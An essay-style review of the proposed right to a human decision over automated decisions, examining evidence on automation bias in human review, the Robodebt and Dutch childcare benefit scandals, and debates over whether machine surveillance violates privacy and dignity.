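On his account, a consumer's right under a data protection statute becomes a human right only if it is universal and inalienable and places obligations on states. States would then have to protect people from private companies too, which would help the loan applicant. "Inalienable" here means that nobody loses the right because of their status or conduct, but it need not mean that everyone has to use it. Someone could let software decide their claim today and insist on a person next year. But customers should not be able to give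 up human review permanently in exchange for a discount from a lender.

Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, finds that supporters of earlier human rights justified them by making moral claims, analysing the problem that the right would address, and pointing to broad political support. He finds the first two kinds of argument in the debate about automated decisions. Legislators have appealed to dignity, participation and accountability, and have warned that AI is spreading quickly with uncertain effects. They have said less about global political support, but he expects that to change as more countries adopt such rules.

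He has a fair amount of evidence for this. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject some solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. An African Union convention with a similar rule came into force in 2023 after 15 states joined. Djeffal also reproduces rules on automated decisions from Morocco, Senegal, Russia and Uruguay, among others. *The right to human decision* counts endorsements by governments with authority over most of the world's population, although many of these are only ethics guidelines.

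Shany's tests are mostly descriptive, as he acknowledges. A proposal that passes them resembles earlier human rights, and states may well recognise it, but that does not prove they should. Huq's objections, for example, belong in the analysis of the problem, where legislators are supposed to weigh costs against benefits, but a legislature could ignore the errors human reviewers might add and still produce the kind of justification Shany describes.

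The countries counted also differ in what they support. Shany himself notes that the right takes different forms in different laws. A government that lets people appeal to a human has not thereby endorsed a ban on automated decisions.

*Taming the Digital Leviathan* (Langford, 2020) examines automation under two rights that treaties already contain, the right to social security and the right to a fair trial. A UN committee has interpreted the right to social security as requiring access to a *system* that protects people against risks such as unemployment. Such a system can consist of officials, computers or both. Norway was already calculating housing benefits automatically in 1972.

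Langford acknowledges failures, including half a million faulty debt notices that the Australian government sent to people on benefits and 1,132 eligibility errors in Ontario. But he found no sign of the Ontario problem in later audits, and he warns against comparing bad software with an imaginary humane bureaucracy. He recommends minimising danger whether it comes from people or machines, and notes that Australian campaigners fought the debt notices with a website that automated complaints. If a state can satisfy these rights with well-run software, they entitle claimants to a system that works, much as Huq proposes, and not to a human decision.

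### The Council of Europe's two conventions

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has written two treaties that are relevant to the right to a human decision. Its 1981 data protection convention, Convention 108, had no rule on automated decisions. The modernised 2018 version, Convention 108+, gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A state may make exceptions through a law that includes suitable safeguards. According to Shany, 31 states had ratified Convention 108+ by December 2023. It needs 38 ratifications to come into force.

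This is mainly a right to a hearing. A lender that invited a refused applicant to respond, and seriously considered the response, would comply even if the original refusal was automatic. The text does not require a person to consider the response, so a program that could read the applicant's letter and change the result might also satisfy the literal wording. The drafters probably assumed a person would do this, because few programs in 2018 could have understood such a letter.

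The second treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. States that join must take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy when they or others acting for them use AI. If an AI system significantly affects human rights, they must provide effective procedural safeguards, give people enough information to contest decisions the system made or substantially influenced, and let them complain to an authority. The explanatory report mentions human review as an example of a safeguard, but the convention does not create a right to it. States also have some freedom in how they deal with private companies, so the convention does not guarantee much to someone a bank has turned down.

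Human control of AI has since become a diplomatic aim. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A government could honour such an agreement by supervising its systems as a whole while still letting them refuse individual claims without a human decision.

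### Review, opting out and bans

A right to review, a right to opt out of automation and a ban on automating a whole class of decisions differ greatly in how many decisions they require people to make. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and its software refuses 20,000 of them. An official needs half an hour to decide a claim and works 1,600 hours a year.

| Form of the right | Assumption | Human decisions a year | Officials needed | Example |
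|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 10% of those refused ask | 2,000 | 0.6 | Appeals against French administrative algorithms |
| Opting out | 5% of all claimants ask | 5,000 | 1.6 | The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is not binding |
| Ban | Nobody has to ask | 100,000 | 31 | French court decisions based on personality profiles |

Review takes little work because it is mostly limited to people who are unhappy with the result and know that they can complain. It suits those who think people are owed a chance to contest a decision. It does not help claimants who give up after the first letter, and it cannot undo a night already spent in jail.

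Opting out is closer to the optional right that Susienka's argument supports, because a human considers the case from the start. However, the choice must be real, and a claimant who needs rent money has no real choice if a human decision would take months. People must also understand the choice before they know the result, when most have little reason to think about it.

A ban protects everyone, including people who would never complain. It makes the most sense where a mistake is hard to undo or where the decision belongs to a particular office, as a criminal sentence belongs to a judge. Celeste and De Gregorio report that the French ban on court decisions based on automated personality profiles is still in force. Italy's 2025 AI law is broader and reserves for judges all decisions on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings.

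But a ban cannot guarantee good human decisions. If the agency in the example could afford only five officials and they had to decide every claim, each claim would get less than five minutes. Claimants would have a human decision in the legal sense, but probably not the attention that Susienka thinks they are owed. Some of them would be better off with software for the routine cases and half an hour of an official's time if something went wrong.

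All three forms also depend on being able to tell a human decision from a machine's. *The right to human decision* warns that this will become harder as people and AI systems work together. An official might ask a language model to summarise a claim, accept its suggested result and rewrite its reasons in their own words. A ban on solely automated decisions would permit this, but the Colombian court's rule would not allow a judge to do it. The claimant could not tell from the signed letter whether the official or the model had made the decision.

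## Whether human review corrects automated decisions

A right to a human decision helps the person affected only if the human sometimes improves on the machine's result. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that assume human oversight does this. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, because they miss an algorithm's mistakes and often make the decision worse when they overrule it. A review requirement can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use.

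Keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

### Experiments with bad advice

In an experiment on automation bias summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

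Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct an AI's racial bias. For each task, the 528 participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Without advice, or with even-handed advice, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. But the researchers had made the résumés about equally good, so no single recommendation looked like a mistake. Participants could detect the bias only by comparing many recommendations, and someone who reviews one refusal at a time has the same problem.

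Warning people about the bias may not be enough. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its AI's advice as often as the second group followed the fair AI's.

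They may have had a financial reason, because the researchers paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed. The discriminatory hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85%) on the data used to build it. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from three Dutch experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 people and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. In all three experiments, most participants overrode the prediction, and they gave an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's.

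Participants in the second experiment did show "selective adherence", which means following advice when it fits a prejudice. They were more willing to accept a low prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal described below.

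The most likely reason these results differ is that the Dutch participants could see evidence against the prediction, while Wilson's participants had no evidence against a biased recommendation. The radiologists had the mammograms, but a mammogram is hard to read, and a suggestion can influence what someone sees in it.

### When people did correct the machine

A technical fault made the software at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show staff some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The staff could look up the family's records themselves.

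*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in another American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal into foster care. Children in this group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

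The social workers considered more than the score when deciding which families to investigate. The algorithm relied on past records, while the workers also knew what the caller had just reported. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to think about how the family's circumstances had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

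These teams made the decision themselves, using a score as one piece of evidence. A reviewer who receives a finished refusal starts from the machine's answer and has to find a reason to disagree with it.

The evidence on language models is mixed and mostly medical. In the cardiology trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of responses from the model AMIE. Doctors who worked with AMIE usually spotted its hallucinations and made fewer errors overall in their assessments. However, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which doctors followed a state-of-the-art model even when it was wrong. Training may help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation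 with 20 radiology residents, more training was associated with about 90% lower odds of automation bias, though with so few people the true effect could be much smaller.

The more accurate a machine is, the harder it also is for a reviewer to reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but reverses a share *f* of its correct decisions. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With 40 mistakes in 100 refusals, as in the earlier loan example, the reviewer has to be more than one and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. With only 5 mistakes, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely. A fairly good reviewer who corrects 3 of the 5 mistakes but reverses 4 of the 95 correct refusals increases the number of mistakes from 5 to 6.

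### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only annual totals. When the two records disagreed, officials used to ask employers or the recipient for payslips. From 2015, under a scheme later known as Robodebt, the government instead divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, unless they could prove otherwise.

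Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights on benefits | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings assumed after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
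| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | A$50 | No claim |
| Alleged overpayment | A$450 | A$0 |

The claimant reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the government demands 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. Averaging was least reliable for people with irregular work, and many benefit claimants have irregular work. Some of the debts concerned earnings from several years earlier, and many people no longer had the payslips that would have shown they owed nothing.

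In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people on this basis and collected A$751 million. It repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then another A$475 million in a 2025 settlement. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) puts the total at $2.4 billion. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

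People were involved at almost every stage of the scheme. In the first year, officials applied the averages by hand, but this gave recipients no protection because the officials had instructions to use the same formula. After the system went online in 2016, recipients could still try to reach an official, but the early letters left out the number of the dedicated helpline. In 2017, a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department to explain how the scheme was producing false debts, but the department continued the scheme.

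Independent reviewers noticed the mistake. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a more public ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept using averaging on everyone else. Carney had the time, knowledge and authority to correct each case before him, but he could not change the rule. Government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that the plan might need a change in the law.

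### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid a childcare allowance to working parents, who had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority often reclaimed the entire allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all of it. The authority also treated many parents as fraudsters because of small errors on their forms, and then refused to let them repay in instalments.

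From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for checking, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory. Staff checked the selected applications by hand, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe, so an official examined these parents' claims from the start. But Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the software gave staff no reasons for its selections. An official who receives a file marked as high risk, without reasons, may treat an ordinary missing receipt as confirmation of the risk.

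Much of the harm did not depend on the model. In 2014 officials stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency, without examining each family. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate these parents, but managers disregarded her advice. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

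In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the next month. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes.

The Dutch parents received more human attention than the Australians, but from people who already suspected them and were applying a harsh rule. Dutch officials believed that the law forbade the kind of exception defenders of human decisions often hope for, such as excusing a parent's missing receipt, and for years the court agreed with them.

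### Who takes the blame

A review can also protect the organisation by shifting blame onto the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its designers. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them with a confusing emergency.

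Green finds the same shift of blame in government, citing the Detroit police as an example. In 2020 they arrested Robert Williams for theft after face recognition software wrongly matched him to an image of the thief. The police chief blamed poor detective work. That was partly fair, since a detective could have checked where Williams had been at the time. But blaming the detectives diverted attention from the decision to use the software at all.

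A reviewer deserves blame for missing a mistake if a conscientious person with the same time and information would have caught it. An official who has two minutes per file and sees only a score would usually miss it, and the responsibility then lies mainly with whoever designed the job.

### What a reviewer needs

Of the requirements for human review, the authority to overturn a decision is the easiest to write into law, but also the easiest to undermine. A loan officer may be allowed to reverse any refusal but have to write a page of reasons each time, while confirming one takes a click. In the experiments reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI suggestions corrected fewer of them when a correction took extra effort. A bank could even out the effort by requiring a short reason for either decision. It would also have to stop treating a reversal that turns out badly as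 worse than a bad refusal, which nobody ever discovers.

The reviewer also needs information that the software did not have or could not use, such as a letter or phone call from the applicant. Explanations of the software's output are a poor substitute. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's answer, whether or not it was right. It also notes that a person reviewing a credit score cannot predict the future any better than the model can.

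Training has to include practice at finding mistakes. The AI Act requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act gives too little weight to the design and working conditions that cause it. An employee who must clear 200 files a day will approve most of them even after taking a course on automation bias.

An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch mistakes by giving them files with known errors, as airports do when they show baggage screeners test images of weapons. It also has to include files without errors, or reviewers who reverse every decision will score well. The test works for errors such as a wrong income figure, but less well where people disagree about the right answer, as they do about what makes a set of hiring decisions fair.

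### Who gets a person

Good review takes time, so organisations may reserve it for their best customers. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* defines its title term as "the unearned ability to bypass AI" and receive personal treatment from humans. Affluent people can hire a lawyer while others rely on legal software. Social media companies give prominent users a human review while software removes ordinary users' posts. Lévesque thinks this breeds resentment, because it suggests that the elite live under different rules.

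Lévesque gives the example of families who seek mental health care. If they use Medicaid, their records can feed a system that flags possible child mistreatment, while families who pay a private therapist leave no such record. In this example, the richer families mainly buy privacy. Giving the poorer families a human reviewer would still leave them under a suspicion the richer families never face.

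A human is not always the better option, either. Travellers are usually happy to use an automated passport gate and avoid the officer. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Many lenders would therefore let software handle the clear cases and send the rest to a loan officer. But Sargeant and colleagues warn that software's predictions are often least certain for groups with little data in its records. Recent immigrants might then wait weeks for an officer, who could be lenient or strict, while applicants with long credit histories get an answer in seconds. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer the uncertain score with a warning, although they accept that this may not improve the decision.

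People with money usually have a choice between a human and an automated decision, and enough influence to make the human listen. A legal right to a human decision could extend that choice to everyone, but the influence is harder to provide. If a bank gives its wealthy customers an experienced manager and everyone else a temporary worker with a script, both groups have formally exercised the same right.

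### Repairing the right or replacing it

Defenders of the right can reply that bad human review is a reason to improve the review. Courts have dealt with cases in which lawyers slept through trials, and defendants still have the right to a lawyer. Human involvement also has purposes other than correcting errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination, and Susienka's argument does not depend on humans being more accurate.

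The reply answers those who would abolish review because it is often done badly, but it is less convincing as a defence of a system that is already running. A claimant whose benefits stop this month gains nothing from the possibility of better reviewers later, and the agency may have adopted the software only because it promised that someone would check the results. Green therefore wants the agency, before it starts, to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

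Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, propose something similar within existing European law. They think human intervention should be less an individual's claim and more a part of the organisation's accountability, its duty to comply with the GDPR and be able to prove it. The organisation would examine the role of its reviewers in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before risky uses of data, and keep it up to date. A bank would have to show what its reviewers see, how long they have and how often they change a result.

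Review by a regulator can address a weakness of the individual right. If a loan officer takes part in a refusal, Article 22 normally does not apply, and Lazcoz and de Hert note that the applicant has no right to find out about the officer's role. The SCHUFA judgment has since helped applicants whose lenders rely heavily on a credit score bought from another company, but they still have to find out that the lender did so. A regulator can ask for the records of every refusal and would notice if the officer had agreed with the score in thousands of consecutive cases.

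Lazcoz and de Hert called Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right" in 2022. That description is harder to defend since SCHUFA and the fine against Uber, although it took a regulator to impose the fine. Accountability also has a weakness, because the organisation writes its own assessment and has an interest in finding its reviewers effective. Individual complaints are one of the few ways to learn that an assessment is wrong. Carney's rulings could have served that purpose in Australia if anyone had been obliged to act on them. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their assessments, so a refused applicant usually cannot tell whether asking for a review has ever changed anyone's result.

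## Whether being watched by a machine injures dignity

A refused applicant at least knows about the refusal and can ask someone to reconsider. People whose messages a program reads may never find out, and if the program does nothing with what it reads, there is no decision to review. Any complaint they have must then be about the watching itself. Whether that complaint is justified depends on what privacy is for and whether software can watch anybody.

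### Privacy as an aspect of dignity

In 1881 a Michigan court upheld damages for a woman whose doctor had brought a man with no medical training to her home while she gave birth. She let him stay because she thought he was an assistant, and only later learned that he wasn't.

William Prosser, a leading American authority on civil wrongs, thought the law against intrusion existed to prevent mental distress. As *Internet, Privacy, and Progressive Halakhah* explains, he was therefore puzzled that courts awarded damages to people who had suffered no serious mental harm. In a 1964 article reprinted as *Privacy as an aspect of human dignity* (2009), the legal scholar Edward Bloustein replied that intrusion is an affront to someone's personality, whether or not it upsets them. On this view, the man wronged the Michigan woman as soon as he came into the room, and her later distress came from realising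 that he had wronged her.

The philosopher Stanley Benn dealt more directly with secret watching in his 1971 essay *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons* (reprinted 2009). It begins with two people who go into the bushes because they expect nobody to see them there. They decide what to say and do believing they are alone, and a hidden watcher makes that belief false without their knowledge. Benn thought that respecting people means taking account of their attempts to make their own choices based on how they see their situation. A secret watcher disregards how they see it, even if he means no harm and never tells anyone.

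*A Response to Some Philosophical Questions About Privacy* rejects the emphasis on rational choice. It connects privacy with decisions about love, liking and care, so respecting privacy means respecting people as emotional beings. This account fits the couple in the bushes, but it applies less well to someone whose bank secretly tracks where they buy petrol.

### Dignity and liberty

In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004), the legal scholar James Whitman argued that Europeans value privacy mainly as a protection for dignity, while Americans value it mainly as liberty against the state, above all at home. CDT, an American digital rights group, sums up the European demand as "respect me" and the American one as "leave me alone".

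Kluth (2010), in *A tale of two cases*, describes two of Whitman's examples. In 1867 a Paris court sided with the novelist Alexandre Dumas, who wanted to stop the sale of photographs of himself with his lover, although he had posed for them. In America, newspapers reported that Oliver Sipple, who had helped save President Gerald Ford from an assassin in 1975, was gay, which his family had not known. He sued the newspapers and lost.

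Phenomenal World's *Discretion Differential* calls the contrast "far from perfectly neat". Bloustein was American, and so were Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article based privacy on the principle of an "inviolate personality".

A defender of the liberty theory can object to a search that finds nothing. A police officer who enters a house without a warrant, looks around and leaves has violated the owner's rights. But the objection is to unchecked state power, so it applies less strongly to surveillance by a website or an employer.

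### Posner's argument

In December 2005 the press revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had been monitoring some Americans without warrants. The NSA gathers far more data than its officers could read, so computers first search it for names, phone numbers and other clues. Responding to the news in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, the federal judge Richard Posner (2005) argued that machines cannot invade privacy by collecting and processing data, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought the computer search even protected privacy by keeping most messages away from officers.

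The only good reason he saw to stop officers from reading the rest was that they might use it to blackmail or intimidate the administration's opponents. He thought this unlikely because American government had become "a sieve" and could not keep such an abuse secret for long.

In a later essay, *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner separates the fear that someone will use information against us from the dislike of a stranger seeing it. He imagines a woman who learns that a man in a remote country saw secretly taken nude photographs of her before somebody destroyed them. Posner accepts that her distress is a harm, even though nothing else came of it. By the same reasoning, she would suffer no harm if she never found out, and she would have little to be embarrassed about if a computer had processed the photographs instead.

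*A New Frontier* (McGinnis and Molzberger, 2014) adds that a search by fixed rules removes officials' discretion. An officer with access to everyone's email can look up a former wife, but a program that searches only for listed names cannot.

### Replies to Posner

The philosopher Samir Chopra argues in *Computer Programs Are People, Too* (The Nation) that programs act on behalf of the people who deploy them, and that the law should treat them as those people's legal agents. An agency whose program had read messages could then no longer claim that nobody had read them, just as a bank cannot deny knowing what its clerk has read.

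Advances in AI have made this reply much stronger. Posner described a search for names and numbers, and an officer had to read the results before anything happened to a suspect. An AI agent can now read a message, infer that its writer is depressed, and cancel a job interview without anyone else seeing the message. Suppose a program reads messages from a million people a day and acts against 1,000 of them. By Posner's test, none of those 1,000 people has lost any privacy, though each would have lost some if a clerk had glanced at the message and forgotten it.

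Posner could fairly answer that the 1,000 have a different grievance, about the cancelled interview. The other 999,000 people can then complain only that the program could have acted against them too.

In *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, Chopra (2014) reports a friend's objection that a search by software is like one by a sniffer dog, which people mind less than a search by an officer. But a dog trained to find drugs can't tell its handler which novel is in the suitcase. A program that looks for one phone number is fairly similar to the dog, but a language model that can describe everything it searches is not. As the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, points out, a smarter mind learns more from the same data, whether human or artificial.

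Another reply is that stored messages remain available to people. Manhattan Institute's *Computers Can't Eavesdrop* defends Posner by arguing that most data passed through the NSA's machines without any person learning what it contained. That defense works only if the agency then deletes the data. An officer who once needed a week to read someone's mailbox can now ask for a one-page summary, so a lack of time no longer protects most people. Posner's description of the government as a "sieve" also weakens his case, because a government that cannot keep its own secrets may not keep anyone else's. Still, prompt and reliable deletion would fully answer this reply.

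Some people object to being catalogued at all. The German court in the microcensus case had a similar fear in 1969, when no state could have catalogued everyone's entire personality. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* notes that telephone surveillance once required a listener for each call, a limit AI has removed. AI can also combine messages, purchases and movements into a description of each person, which makes the court's fear much more realistic. But this objection does not apply to a program that reads a message and deletes it without adding to any profile.

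Official discretion returns when an agency gives an AI system a broad instruction such as "find people who may cause trouble". Somebody chose that instruction, and the model has to decide what counts as trouble.

The European Court of Human Rights has taken a middle position, that interception interferes with privacy even if no person reads the messages, but that human examination makes the interference worse. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, it treated bulk interception as a process that interferes more with private life at each stage. Collecting a message and immediately discarding it is a minor interference, while examination by an analyst is a much more serious one.

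### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme that gave the agency access to data held by internet companies. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether the news deterred people from reading about terrorism. Penney took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a US government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and added up their views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014, which came to more than 81 million in total.

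He fitted two straight lines to the data, one before the disclosures and one after, using the equation

*views* = *a* + *b* × *month* + *c* × *after* + *d* × *months since June 2013* + *error*.

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, so *c* measures any sudden jump or fall, and *d* measures any change in the slope.

Penney found a sudden fall of about 694,000 views, or 24%. Before June, views had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month. These figures leave out the article on Hamas, which attracted 1.2 million views during the Gaza war of July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. Including it makes the sudden fall larger, at about a third, but the change in trend is no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving that article out.

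Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that month. Penney therefore compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles on subjects unlikely to worry readers. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%, those of articles on infrastructure by 2%, and those of articles on domestic security agencies by 19%, although the last fall was not statistically significant. After he corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months, the falls were 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for those on security agencies.

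Penney also asked 415 people how likely they were to avoid each of the 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint of 3, so most topics did not seem to them especially dangerous to read about.

The study became evidence in a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, against the NSA. Alan Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, criticised it on behalf of the US Justice Department. He pointed out that views peaked in April 2013 and were falling in May, before the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing in April could have temporarily increased views of articles such as "improvised explosive device". Wikipedia also tends to lose readers in summer, when students are on holiday.

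The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) also noted that Penney counted only desktop views. Mobile phones accounted for about 12% of all Wikipedia views at the start of the period and 32% at the end. If total views had stayed the same, desktop views would still have fallen by 23%, from 88% of the total to 68%.

The move to phones was gradual, so it could explain a downward slope but hardly a sudden fall in June. It should also have affected the infrastructure articles. The Boston bombing better explains the fall, because it would have raised views of the terrorism articles but not most of the others. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, called Salzberg's analysis flawed, tried other months as the turning point and concluded that June fitted best. Salzberg replied that a model with only one turning point was wrong whichever month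 it used. He also extended the data to 2018, with a rough correction for phones, and found no long-term decline after June 2013.

An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell 5% after the disclosures. According to Salzberg, this effect was smaller and not statistically significant once they adjusted for other variables. The news seems likely to have deterred some readers for a while, but Penney's figure of 24% is probably too high, and there is little evidence of a permanent effect.

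*Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (2021) did not settle the matter. The Fourth Circuit ended the lawsuit because continuing it would have risked exposing state secrets.

Surveillance deters people only if they know about it or suspect it, so even a large chilling effect could not show what is wrong with surveillance that stays secret. PRISM deterred nobody from reading about dirty bombs until the public heard about it. In its 1983 Census judgment, the German Federal Constitutional Court was also concerned about people who suspect that someone is recording what they do.

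### Human and algorithmic monitors

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) found in most of their experiments that people minded surveillance more when no human was watching. If Posner is right about why people dislike surveillance, they should mind it less. Schlund and Zitek first asked 107 people to remember a time when a person had monitored them and a time when AI had.

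In the next two experiments, students met on Zoom to think up themes for an amusement park. They were told that either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring them. The "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, all the students received a message telling them to produce more ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions. In a fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where a person or an algorithm analysed some of their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them helpful feedback.

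| Experiment | Measure | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories (107 people) | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.32 |
| Amusement park, first version (157) | Criticised the monitoring | 31% | 7% |
| | Attractions listed | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Amusement park, second version (117) | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| | Criticised the monitoring | 12% | 0% |
| | Attractions listed | 6.2 | 7.7 |
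| Call centre, evaluation (422) | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Call centre, feedback (392) | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 3.18 | 3.03 |

In the first amusement-park experiment, the research assistant spoke to the students, while the AI sent a written message and stayed in the meeting throughout. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in the second version, and the gaps shrank but did not disappear. The 12% who complained about the AI in the second version were only 7 of 60 students. Some students may also have been too polite to criticise a research assistant.

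The students may have produced less because they were resisting the AI, as Schlund and Zitek suggest, or because its message discouraged them more. A reduced sense of autonomy did not statistically explain the lower output. One student's complaint that the monitoring "wasn't that accurate" was about being misjudged rather than being watched.

In the call-centre experiment, the purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether a human or an algorithm did it. Changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to feedback raised participants' sense of autonomy by 0.69 points, about twice the 0.36-point gap between human and algorithm when the purpose was evaluation. When the purpose was feedback, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Schlund and Zitek also cite Raveendhran and Fast (2021), who found that people accepted tracking more readily when an algorithm alone gave them feedback.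 Posner's point about embarrassment therefore seems right when little depends on the result, but when a job might depend on it, people worry more about what the watcher will do than about whether it is conscious.

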